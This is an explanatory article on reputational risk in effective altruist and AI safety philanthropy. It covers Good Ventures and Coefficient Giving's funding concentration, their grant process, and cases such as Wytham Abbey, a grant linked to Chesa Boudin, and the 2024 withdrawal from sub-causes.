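# Reputational risk in effective altruist and AI safety grantmaking

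## Who funds this work and what reputational risk means

Reputational risk in grantmaking is the chance that a grant will make people think less of the funder, its other grantees or the movement around them, and cause practical problems as a result. Any foundation can face it, but it matters more than usual in effective altruism and AI safety because one married couple supplies much of the money, and their refusal can decide whether a project exists. The subject became a public dispute in June 2024, when the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, withdrew from some smaller funding areas, partly because of non-financial drawbacks.

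Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or hour. Its causes vary widely. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) mentions bed nets, cheap eye surgery, AI safety and shrimp welfare. A donor who joined the movement to fund bed nets may therefore be asked about shrimp welfare.

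AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, either through misuse or because people lose control of them. Effective altruists were among its first funders, though many who now work in the field have no tie to the movement. The rationalist community, a network around the online forum LessWrong concerned with reasoning well and with risks from AI, overlaps with both. Many of its members value decoupling, which means judging a person's idea on one subject separately from that person's other views or reputation. Someone who decouples readily will see little reason to turn down a good project because of its founder's associates, but a donor who expects journalists and politicians not to decouple will see a reason to do so.

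### The donors and their advisers

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. The foundation has no staff, and Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, looks for grants on its behalf. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has written that one large reason for keeping it separate from Good Ventures was a long-standing ambition to work with many donors.

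Coefficient Giving's staff recommend grants, and a donor such as Good Ventures funds them, which is a legally separate act. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that most staff work at two entities that make no grants, while the money comes from Good Ventures, from donor-advised funds or from two sister bodies, a public charity and a social welfare organisation. Tuna and Moskovitz are still closely involved, since Tuna chairs the boards of the two entities where most staff work and Moskovitz sits on both boards.

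Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, its highest total so far, and over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That leaves roughly $800 million from Good Ventures. This is consistent with *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025), which reported that the couple behind Good Ventures had given more than $600 million that year by early November and had placed $10 billion in the foundation. The outside share rose from about 15 percent in 2024 to about a fifth in 2025, but the total is rising faster. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion for the year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that outside donors gave mostly to global health in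 the two years before the organisation changed its name, so AI safety probably depends on Good Ventures more than the overall split suggests.

The best public comparison of AI safety funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which Manifund, a small online grantmaking platform, updates regularly. Its November 2026 edition lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, or 72 percent of the roughly $566 million from all the funders in its main table. The next largest were Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, with $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, with $35 million. For 2026 the bulletin projects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving out of about $1.85 billion, which would lower its share to 54 percent. Much of that drop depends on an estimated $250 million from the new OpenAI Foundation,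 which had not yet published a list of its AI grants.

These are rough numbers, and some money appears in two rows because one funder gave it to another. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a lower figure for 2025, with $351 million in commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. Using that figure only lowers the 2025 share to about 69 percent. But a count by organisation understates how much of the field depends on one person, because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and is paying for $29 million of the $63 million it recommended.

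### FTX and the dependence on one donor

For much of 2022, the field seemed to be gaining a second donor of similar size. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was then the best-known advocate of effective altruism, and the exchange's philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, gave to AI safety and other work on long-term risks. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the money disappeared. People who had started projects expecting that money had to compete for the remaining funding.

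In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), the forum post that announced that year's withdrawal, Moskovitz wrote that he had never thought two donors were enough, but that FTX's arrival had felt like momentum. Once FTX was gone, he wrote, he became fixated on the shortage of funders again. The collapse hurt the movement's reputation as well as its budget. Nearly four years later, Berger told Smith that the effective altruist label had "a lot of baggage" and had taken many reputational hits. So the largest remaining donor was funding a larger share of the field just as association with it became a greater reputational risk.

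This dependence of a field on one or a few donors is called funder concentration. Benjamin Todd, who had advised on a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, estimated its effects in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024). He put Good Ventures at more than half of all philanthropic AI safety funding, and noted that organisations eligible for its money often got 80 percent of their income from it. Groups in the categories it would not fund could reach perhaps a quarter of the available capital, and he estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the round he worked on. These are one informed person's guesses, but Coefficient Giving has expressed a similar view. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it said it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal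 spending on AI safety, in part because Good Ventures had passed on some outstanding ones. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors at the time, so its range may be somewhat high.

More donors would reduce the dependence. If Anthropic and OpenAI go ahead with the share listings they were planning when Smith wrote in September 2026, many new donors could emerge. It is less clear whether they would make grantmaking bolder. Berger warned in the letter for 2025 that working with more donors creates a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution, since an unusual grant could put off any of them.

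### How a grant reaches the donor

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, most grants begin when an investigator on its staff identifies a person or organisation, holds a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. People who answer an open call for proposals can skip this stage. If the colleagues agree, the investigator spends one to three months on the case and asks for around 20 hours of the candidate's time. The investigator's manager and senior leadership then read a fuller write-up and decide on "conditional approval", often within two weeks. After this approval, Coefficient Giving formally recommends the grant to Good Ventures or another funding partner, which carries out legal checks and decides whether to fund it.

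The donor makes the final decision on a grant but rarely rejects one at that stage. Over 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have been funded, and most of the exceptions were cancellations or delays that the grantee requested. Reputational objections take effect earlier, usually through a staff member's prediction of what the donor will accept, so the high funding rate doesn't show that donors seldom object. An investigator who knows that Good Ventures will not support a certain kind of group has little reason to contact one. A senior colleague can stop a proposed grant at the short note, and leadership can stop it at conditional approval. Objections can also arise at renewal, because staff investigate again when a grant runs out, and the grantee may have become controversial in the meantime.

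Open Philanthropy has described a class of "discretionary" grants that had a much shorter approval process but still had to pass some basic checks against creating risks for Open Philanthropy itself. Since then, its AI and biosecurity teams have shortened their procedure so that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. This leaves fewer people to raise an objection, and the decision presumably depends more on the investigator's own sense of where the limits are.

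Donors also set limits in advance. Open Philanthropy's October 2025 appeal for more funders gave the example of conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy but "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". Staff can still recommend such groups to other donors. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, concluded more generally that because several donors each have their own preferences and limitations, the spread of grants no longer reflects what his leadership team would recommend if unconstrained, and that it never perfectly had. A refusal by Good Ventures is therefore weak evidence that the staff thought the work was poor. Applicants may be unable to tell whether they were rejected for the quality of their work or because of a donor's limits, since a rejection at any of these stages looks much the same from outside.

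### Who bears the cost

Suppose three researchers ask for $300,000 to run a summer course on AI safety for graduate students. The course is good and the budget is sensible, but one of the researchers used to keep a blog, and its posts on race would look terrible in a newspaper. A funder who hesitates over the blog is worried about association risk, the part of reputational risk that comes from whom or what a grantee is linked to rather than from the funded work. If the funder worried instead that outsiders would mock a week of the syllabus on whether AI systems can suffer, the reputational risk would come from the work itself.

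The harm could fall on four parties, one of which is the donor personally. Moskovitz listed non-financial burdens that included anxiety about retribution for the couple's political work and the limited energy he spends on every area he supports. He was concerned about insiders as well as hostile outsiders. He later explained that when he wrote of his "attack surface", he meant attacks from effective altruists who wanted to argue about where the limits of his giving should lie.

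The funder's other grantees can also suffer, especially those who need to persuade politicians. Coefficient Giving argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in work such as delivering medicines, because the source of a group's funding affects its positioning and influence. A think tank could lose a meeting because of the summer course if both have the same funder, even if the think tank has never heard of the course.

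Grants can also affect the movement's reputation. In a 2024 comment, Moskovitz said the disputed areas harmed effective altruism's brand "and not just us personally", and he believed the movement's declining appeal to other funders was related to its spread into such areas. (He withdrew an affirmation in the same comment because readers had misunderstood it.) Harm to the cause of AI safety is a separate risk, since many of its supporters would not call themselves effective altruists. Moskovitz's example of this risk was research on whether AI systems have minds that matter morally. He thought it encouraged people to believe that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when that is one of many routes to catastrophe.

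Refusing a grant does not protect all four equally. If another donor pays for the summer course, Moskovitz and the think tank are no longer linked to it. The movement and the cause still are, because a reader who takes AI safety to be about conscious machines will do so whoever pays. Moskovitz has said that he hopes a more diverse group of funders will support all of this work, so that the expense and the other burdens are more widely shared. That would address the worry about his own name and time, but it would do much less to protect the cause, unless the link to the field's largest donor is what attracts the attention.

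### Other grounds for refusal

The same application could fail for reasons unrelated to reputation. The funder might doubt the value of the work because few students from earlier courses went on to work in the field. The investigator might be a close friend of one of the three researchers, which is a conflict of interest. Or the donor might think it wrong for students to practise by building chatbots that deceive strangers.

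A rough test of whether an objection is about reputation is to imagine that nobody will ever find out who paid. The objection to the blog would then be much weaker. The poor results would be unchanged, and a donor who thinks it wrong to deceive strangers would still object.

Conflicts of interest are harder to separate from reputational risk, because Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones, and a perceived conflict is partly a matter of reputation. But the organisation can address a conflict by telling the other approvers about the friendship, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the case, and still fund the course. Changing the reviewer would not resolve the problem with the blog. Sometimes one measure addresses both kinds of risk. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that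 it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes a financial interest in companies that their policy grants might affect, and leaves critics with one less easy accusation to make.

Someone who judges grants purely by their consequences might reply that an estimate of a grant's value should count damage to the cause like any other harm. That seems right as arithmetic, but the evidence about such damage is much weaker than the evidence about a grant's direct results. An investigator can count how many former students work in AI safety, but can only guess at the effect of an article that nobody has written.

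Real refusals also mix these grounds. One participant in the 2024 discussion suggested that Moskovitz just did not want to keep funding things he did not endorse, and that bad press was not his main fear. Moskovitz replied that this was part of the reason but not all of it. He said he had thought about insect welfare for a long time and could perhaps be convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, but had not been convinced yet. He would rather see someone who felt strongly about it take over. His reasons were mostly doubt about the work's value, together with a shortage of attention, and neither depends on press coverage.

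## Earlier grants that brought criticism on their funders

In its early years, Open Philanthropy argued publicly that a good funder should expect criticism. Holden Karnofsky, who then approved its recommendations jointly with Tuna, made the case in a 2016 essay, *Hits-based Giving*. He compared philanthropy to venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky gave the example of two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so he would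 see them as equally promising.

Karnofsky took a similar view of controversy. All else equal he preferred to avoid it, but he thought a funder who tried hard to do so would miss many of the best grants. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, whom a history of the contraceptive pill credits as the only funder of the crucial early research. He thought governments and other funders neglected the pill because it was so controversial, and that this was partly why a single donor could achieve so much. He also mentioned the Rockefeller Foundation's work on crop yields and conservative donors' long effort to change the American legal profession, and said that none of these successes had been free of controversy. He expected outsiders to see such a funder as overconfident and underinformed, and he admitted that they would sometimes be right.

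Karnofsky worried that staff would avoid good grants because they were already imagining how to justify them in public. So he had one group of staff make the case for a grant internally, and other people write the public explanation after decision-makers had approved the basic idea. He also wanted the person who knew most about a cause to make most decisions about it, even if that person was friends with many of the grantees. But staff had to tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, and Karnofsky ruled out deception and coercion. He also recommended considering the most damage a project could plausibly do if it were misguided.

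Karnofsky's historical examples can't show how often controversial grants succeed, since he picked them because they had succeeded, a possible bias he acknowledged in a footnote. The comparison to venture capital is a bigger problem, because an investor in a failed company usually loses only the money invested, while a grant that causes a scandal can also damage other grants. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants like the risky one in his example, which should together prevent 50,000 deaths. If one of them causes a scandal that makes the other 99 grants 1 percent less effective, they prevent about 495 fewer deaths, which is almost the entire expected benefit of the grant that caused it. If the chance of such a scandal is only one in ten, the expected loss is about 50 deaths prevented, and the grant is still well worth making. Nobody knows the real figures, but the case for tolerating controversy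 is much stronger when scandals are rare or affect only the grant that caused them.

It also matters whether the controversy is avoidable. McCormick could not have paid for research on the pill without offending people who opposed contraception. Other grants attract criticism for features that a funder could have changed without much harm to the results.

### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey is a Grade I-listed manor house near Oxford. The Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought it in April 2022 as a venue for workshops and conferences. Open Philanthropy supported the charity with £17 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). One of the people behind the project and his wife also committed a small part of the cost to show they had something at stake.

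The case for the house was that people would get more out of meeting if they stayed together for several days. Max Daniel, who later evaluated the venue for Open Philanthropy, thought some of its events would have happened anyway, but perhaps in a shorter form or without overnight stays, leaving guests less time to talk and get to know each other. Some events probably also benefited from the Wytham team's growing experience as hosts. When Open Philanthropy made the commitment, it expected much more funding than it did a year later, so money was less of a constraint. It had also agreed with Effective Ventures in advance that it would ask for a sale if the venue was not cost-effective. The plan seemed to limit the financial risk because the house, unlike hotel bookings, would keep some resale value.

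The Open Philanthropy employee who investigated the grant also sat on the board of the charity that received it. Karnofsky's essay had defended making grants despite close ties, as long as decision-makers knew about them. But someone who belongs to both organisations may struggle to imagine how the purchase will look to outsiders.

The purchase became widely known in December 2022, about a month after FTX went bankrupt. Critics called the house a castle. The purchase was easy to criticize because a movement that urged people to spend money where it would do the most good had spent millions on a mansion for its own meetings. The timing also encouraged people to connect the house with FTX, which had funded Effective Ventures but had not provided the £17 million. In 2026, Civil Society still called the owner "crypto-backed" in a headline, although the article said that the money for the house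 was "non-crypto".

Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, did not object to it. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, he called this a personal mistake. He had judged that the purchase was not a major risk to Open Philanthropy as an institution, so he thought it was not his place to try to stop it. He had overlooked how easily people could parody the house as an "effective altruist castle", and how much this could hurt people and organisations that had nothing to do with the decision. He had mainly considered the reputational risk to his own organisation, but much of the harm fell on the wider movement.

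Berger regretted the grant because of the reputational harm, not because it had become less cost-effective. It fell below the higher standard that Open Philanthropy adopted when it expected to have less money, but he thought that a funder whose past grants would all meet the higher standard after such a change had been spending too cautiously. This is Karnofsky's argument about failure, which Berger still accepted.

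Cost was also a reason to sell. Daniel found that the running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would pay for the benefits under its new standard, even before counting the money tied up in the building. Some people still suspected that embarrassment had hurried the decision. One commenter on Effective Ventures' *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* argued that the sale made no economic sense for the charity, because the house would either sell at a very large discount or stand empty for a long time.

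The house went on the market in May 2024, and the sale was completed in November 2025 for £5.95 million, according to the charity's accounts. Effective Ventures said that it had lowered the guide price on the advice of property agents, and that it did not want to speculate on a recovery in the market for country estates. The original grant was about £11 million more than the sale price, but the loss on the building was smaller than that because the grant also covered running costs. Still, the commenter was right about the discount, and being able to resell the house protected much less of the money than one might have hoped. Eighteen months on the market doesn't look like a panicked sale, though a charity under less criticism might have waited longer. Effective Ventures had promised the proceeds to high-impact charities, but later decided to spend some of the money on its own general costs.

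The harm in this case came from the funded purchase of a manor house, not from a hidden fact about the grantee. A check at the time of the grant could have caught the problem, although no reviewer could have known that FTX would collapse within the year. Karnofsky's question about the worst plausible case might have been enough if someone had applied it to the movement as well as to Open Philanthropy. His rule that staff should decide on a grant without worrying about how to explain it publicly probably made the problem harder to notice. Writing a paragraph for outsiders on why a charity needed a manor house might have revealed it very quickly.

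His defence of controversial grants also does little to justify this one. The workshops' value did not come from the house's grandeur, and a plain conference centre could also have offered overnight stays and experienced hosts. It would have been much harder to parody, though it might have cost more to rent or been less convenient for researchers in Oxford.

### The grant linked to Chesa Boudin

Chesa Boudin won election as San Francisco's district attorney in November 2019, promising to send fewer people to jail, and voters recalled him in June 2022. In the 2024 forum discussion, Moskovitz wrote that he and Tuna were known "and largely reviled" in the city for supporting Boudin, though he had not voted for him. He said their only connection to Boudin was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that supported Boudin in later years. The couple issued a public clarification, which helped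 a little but did not substantially change what people believed. Moskovitz was replying to a proposal to fund controversial work through an independent endowment, and he gave this example as evidence that critics would still blame the original donor.

He did not name the group. The most likely candidate is Real Justice PAC, a political committee that works to elect reform-minded prosecutors and sheriffs. Open Philanthropy lists four grants to it, of $350,000 and $850,000 in 2018 and $50,000 and $750,000 in 2019. Open Philanthropy says the last grant went into an account that the committee could use only for work outside California. That grant was made in October 2019, a month before Boudin's election, but the restriction should have kept the money out of his campaign.

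A June 2026 *Stipulation, Decision and Order* from California's campaign regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, names Real Justice PAC as the sponsor of a committee against the recall of Boudin. Fox News reported before the vote that Real Justice's federal committee had given the campaign $150,000 and was its largest contributor. If Moskovitz meant this group, the timing supports his account, because the campaign against the recall began more than a year after the last grant. A grantee can also keep producing bad news long after its funding ends. In the June 2026 order, almost seven years after that grant, the commission fined the campaign $4,437 for sending text messages without the required disclosures and for omissions in its financial reports.

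Other parts of his account are harder to defend. Open Philanthropy supported Real Justice PAC's work in other states, but that work was meant to help elect prosecutors with views like Boudin's. Open Philanthropy also recommended $50,000 to San Francisco Rising, a coalition of local groups, partly to help the city's "recently elected prosecutor" carry out reforms. The grant description doesn't name the prosecutor but fits Boudin. The grant was small and paid for policy work after an election, not for a campaign, but it gave San Franciscans some reason to think that Moskovitz's money had helped Boudin.

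The criticism may also have been mostly local. Fox News traced the campaign's money through several linked committees and discussed the billionaire George Soros, who had not backed Boudin, but did not mention Moskovitz or Good Ventures. National media attention came later. Open Philanthropy had handed its criminal justice work to a separate organisation, Just Impact, by the time it became Coefficient Giving in 2025, but Fox News has since reported on criticism of Coefficient Giving for its old grants to groups that wanted to defund the police.

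Most of the harm in this case came from what the grantee did later. The campaign did not exist in 2019, so no background check could have found it then. But a reviewer could have predicted that a group devoted to electing reform-minded prosecutors might defend one in San Francisco, one of the best-known cities to have elected one and close to where many of Moskovitz's colleagues and critics live. The restriction on spending in California, whether meant to meet legal requirements or to avoid this kind of link, was about as strong a safeguard as a funder could ask for. Even so, few people who were angry about Boudin would have known or cared which account the money had gone into.

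This grant fits Karnofsky's essay much better than Wytham Abbey does. Criminal justice reform has well-organised opponents, and helping to elect reformers will anger them. Karnofsky had named Chloe Cockburn, who led that work at Open Philanthropy, as an example of a specialist who should largely determine the strategy in her field. Cockburn investigated the October 2019 grant and the one to San Francisco Rising. So the process worked much as he intended, but Moskovitz took the blame for supporting an official he had not voted for. Karnofsky asked donors to trust the specialist's judgement on what to fund, but he wrote much less about how a donor would feel about being personally criticised for decisions that someone else had mostly made.

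### The Future of Life Institute and Nya Dagbladet

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI and other powerful technologies, attracted similar criticism over a grant it never paid. In 2022, a foundation tied to the Swedish online newspaper Nya Dagbladet applied to the institute for money. After a favourable first review, the institute sent the foundation a letter of intent for $100,000, signed by its president, the physicist Max Tegmark. In January 2023, Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, reported on the letter and described the newspaper as far-right.

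The institute responded that it had already rejected the application because of what its later checks had uncovered, and had never given the foundation any money. It accepted that people could reasonably ask why it had not said no earlier. It promised to do more of its checks at the start, asking for information about an organisation, its staff and its history before moving an application past the first stage, unless it already knew the organisation well or the applicant was clearly safe, such as a major university. It also planned more internal review, and outside review in some cases.

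This is the clearest case of association risk among the three. The risk came from the newspaper's existing reputation, which someone who read Swedish could have checked in an afternoon, and the institute had funded no work that could cause harm. The institute says its checks worked, but only after Tegmark had signed a letter offering the money. A journalist could write a damaging story from that letter without any evidence of a payment.

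An earlier check would also have meant very few lost opportunities. McCormick's money was so valuable partly because of opposition to the pill, but a newspaper's politics don't make a grant to its foundation more effective. Open Philanthropy's early internal review makes this mistake less likely, since a refusal at that stage leaves no signed offer for a journalist to find.

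## Good Ventures leaves a set of areas in 2024

The funders in those three cases dealt with one controversial grant at a time. In June 2024, Good Ventures instead withdrew from a group of areas, including some that had attracted hardly any bad press.

### The announcement

In a three-paragraph statement, *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation said it planned to leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. A sub-cause is a smaller area within a funding programme, such as insect welfare within farm animal welfare. The foundation was not closing any whole programme and generally expected to keep increasing its giving in the areas where it stayed, but by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It had already told the immediately affected grantees, and it wrote that the decision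 did not reflect the value of their work.

Good Ventures said it was leaving these areas because it had spread itself too thin, and its statement did not mention reputation. It had added many areas while trying to reach a "spend-down" rate of giving, which means giving fast enough to use up its money. Each new area took time and energy from the foundation's leaders, and its earlier plans had not allowed for this. It now wanted a smaller number of strategies that its leaders felt "more bought in" on. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, and hoped that other donors would take on some of them.

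Alexander Berger shared the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June 2024, according to the forum's reference page *Good Ventures*. He apologised to grantees for the unwelcome surprise, and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. One reader worried that the exit might be too quick. He argued that a funder that leaves for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work should be extra patient with its grantees, especially when its past grants have made a field dependent on it. He compared this to American rules that require more notice for mass layoffs, because many people then have to look for similar jobs at once.

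The statement describes the decision as "made by Good Ventures and not by the staff of Open Philanthropy". Berger confirmed this in the discussion and added that Good Ventures had not relied on Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits. A pseudonymous commenter suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to drop the areas, and had heard that staff were told to stop working on them and not to look for another donor. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to funding such work with a new partner and planned to do much more to find one. Berger's account is on the record and the commenter's is second-hand, but both could be true if the leaders' policy took time to reach the staff.

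The decision also fitted a change Berger had described some months earlier. He wrote that Tuna, and to a lesser extent Moskovitz, were becoming more involved, so some decisions that staff had recently made on their own would now reflect the couple's views. A forum member asked him for examples and had not received an answer three months later.

### How large the withdrawal was

Good Ventures gave no dollar figure for the areas it was leaving. For a foundation that gives $600 million a year, 5 percent would be $30 million, which could be most of the money in a small field. If that foundation provided $4 million of a field's $5 million annual income, leaving would cut the foundation's giving by about 0.7 percent and the field's income by 80 percent.

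The percentages also cover only money that Good Ventures was already giving, so they exclude the new areas it had decided not to enter and the applications that staff would now turn away. Berger expected Open Philanthropy to set a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention, including grants in areas that remained open.

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, which had lost access to Good Ventures' money. He thought the effect on staff was much larger than the announcement implied. He predicted staff would call the change a huge shift and say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger "certainly" agreed with "non-trivial" but thought "huge" was a judgement call. Moskovitz replied that the problem was inseparable from the lack of other donors, since staff had nobody else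 to refer the grants to. Berger's answer is probably a better guide to the decision's importance than the 5 percent figure, because a small share of the budget can include a large share of the best opportunities.

Berger denied that Good Ventures was moving money from animals to AI, as some readers had assumed. He said the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same, with money from the closed areas going to other work on farm animals. He also said that some of the areas Good Ventures was leaving or declining to enter were related to AI.

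### The list that readers pieced together

The announcement did not name the areas. Berger gave one example, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, but described it as a possible new area that Good Ventures did not plan to fund, not one it was leaving. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (November 2024), Tremlett noted that neither organisation had included a public list and asked affected groups to describe what had happened to them.

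Readers had started making their own lists by then. An early commenter on the announcement named four areas, and Habryka later gave a longer list on LessWrong. Both were outsiders, though Habryka based part of his list on an email he had received and on conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff. The public evidence is stronger for some areas than for others.

| Area | Who listed it | Other public evidence |
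|---|---|---|
| Digital minds research | Both | Berger gave it as an example |
| Insects, shrimp and other invertebrates | Both | Moskovitz wrote that insect welfare had not yet convinced him |
| Wild animal welfare | Both | Tremlett reported that one grantee had described the effect of the cut |
| Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology | Habryka; the early commenter listed gene editing, but was unsure about its scope | None beyond the two lists |
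| Building the rationalist community | Habryka | Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community |
| Right-leaning political work | Habryka | Berger said in October 2025 that Good Ventures would consider more of it in AI policy |

Habryka also named areas where Open Philanthropy had no active programme but where he guessed that most grants had become impossible. These included macrostrategy (research on the large-scale questions that shape humanity's long-term future) and most broad public communication about AI. He was more confident about the areas in the table.

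Good Ventures hoped other donors would fill some of the gaps, but it made this harder by not publishing an official list of the areas it was leaving. One commenter asked how anybody would know to support wild animal welfare if digital minds was the only area named. Moskovitz wrote that he would "choose to be less legible" because people used any additional information as "additional attack surface area". He summed up the attitude in effective altruist communities as "give an inch, fight a mile". Lists compiled by his critics became the most detailed public account of his policy.

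A private list for interested donors could have avoided part of this problem. Berger invited donors to contact Open Philanthropy, so a large donor could presumably have learned about the gaps. Small donors and people thinking of starting a project had to rely on rumours.

### The reasons Moskovitz gave

Most of the public explanation came from Moskovitz's comments under Berger's post. He later deleted his forum account. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, warns that the forum now shows his comments as anonymous and that some of the other anonymous comments are not his. An earlier copy of his profile shows his name on several of the most important comments, including those on conviction, political retribution and the rationalists. For others, the replies address him by name or the text makes clear that he is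 the donor.

Moskovitz first cited limits on his time and energy. During the years of expansion, he wrote, the money had "felt ~infinite", and he and his colleagues had assumed that everything else a funder needs was infinite too. But he spent some energy on almost every area. He had not predicted how this would add up, and had deferred to others for a long time "until it became too much". He now wanted to focus more on AI safety.

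One commenter did not see why digital minds research should need more of a donor's attention than technical AI safety, a far larger field. Moskovitz answered that the same effort is harder for him when he lacks conviction. He contrasted his anxiety about retribution for the couple's national political work, which he had enough conviction to bear, with the opportunity cost of funding insect welfare, where he had less conviction. So he mentioned political exposure as a burden he was already carrying in an election year, not as a reason to stop political work. It presumably left him less patience for arguments about areas he was unsure of.

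Moskovitz also wrote that he believed all the areas were valuable "in expectation anyway". This need not contradict his comments on conviction, because someone can think a project is a good bet without believing in it strongly enough to defend it to hostile strangers. Habryka argued that a donor did not have to explain every grant, since the world tolerates billionaires who buy yachts without justifying them. This seems too optimistic about political giving. The couple's experience with Chesa Boudin suggests that people will associate a donor with a cause whether or not the donor explains it. The argument is stronger for shrimp welfare, which few people outside the movement were asking Moskovitz to defend.

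Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money paid for. He did not want to wake up to find that somebody he loathed had a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". He thought rationalists' norm of decoupling led them to make room for such people, even at other groups' events and in their forums. He wrote that he could not control which norms effective altruists chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

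This reason would apply even if nobody ever found out who paid, because Moskovitz would still know and would still object. One commenter saw a benefit in this, arguing that it is healthier for people who wholeheartedly believe in a cause to pay for it. The same commenter wondered why Moskovitz could delegate the choice of grants to Open Philanthropy but not the responsibility for them. Moskovitz held himself responsible, and the public would too, as his own team had told him when he once proposed an independent endowment.

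His last reason was the harm he saw to the movement's brand and to its appeal to other funders. One reader objected that almost all the previous year's bad press had concerned either the collapse of FTX or areas that Good Ventures was keeping, such as catastrophic risks from AI. The reader said the areas it was leaving had drawn little coverage, except perhaps for Wytham Abbey. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be a lot of negative attention, but said he came from the "less is less" school of PR.

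The reader's point weakens this reason but doesn't refute it. An area can put off a donor without ever appearing in a newspaper, and past coverage is a poor guide to an area that has only just started to grow. But Moskovitz offered no example of a donor who had stayed away because of shrimp or digital minds. Habryka claimed that such work had instead attracted donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Moskovitz found that counterintuitive. Neither had evidence beyond what they knew of the people involved, so such work could attract or deter other donors.

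Moskovitz also gave some evidence against his own hope that more donors would spread the burden. He wrote that when FTX was giving away money, having a second large foundation had not protected him from reputational risk, because outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's [Sam Bankman-Fried's] worldview". A new donor could share the work of explaining and defending grants, but could also do something that damages the other donors.

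### Whether "PR risk" is a fair summary

The argument over Moskovitz's motives began with two guesses by Habryka. The first was that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna didn't think the areas were valuable. The second was that they had strong opinions about things that could hurt their public reputation, or that were "weird" in a way that might place more burdens on them. Moskovitz rejected the first guess but wrote that the second was "basically right", adding that he thought the burdens also fell on the movement.

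Many readers took this as confirmation that the withdrawal was about public relations. Moskovitz then replaced part of his comment with a note saying, "What I thought I was affirming here seems to be universally misunderstood". He explained that he had read the words after "or" in Habryka's guess as going beyond reputation, and had been pleased. When Habryka's later comments seemed to be only about public relations, Moskovitz decided he had been wrong to agree. He asked people to quote him rather than paraphrase him. Habryka responded that he had meant more than public relations all along.

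Moskovitz wrote that "'PR risk' is an unnecessarily narrow mental frame for why we're focusing." He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as other resources that run out sooner than money. Elsewhere he described the areas he had chosen to leave as the overlap of "low conviction + highest pain potential", and repeated that the pain was not only reputational.

He was right that the phrase leaves out too much. It doesn't cover his doubts about insect welfare, or an objection to paying for a platform even if the payment stayed secret. But some of his reasons were reputational in the ordinary sense. He said that his example about digital minds and *Terminator* was not about reputation, perhaps because he was thinking of how the public understands AI risk and not of his own image. Still, he had introduced it to show that some areas harmed the movement's brand, which is its reputation.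 He also wrote that he could not separate himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise".

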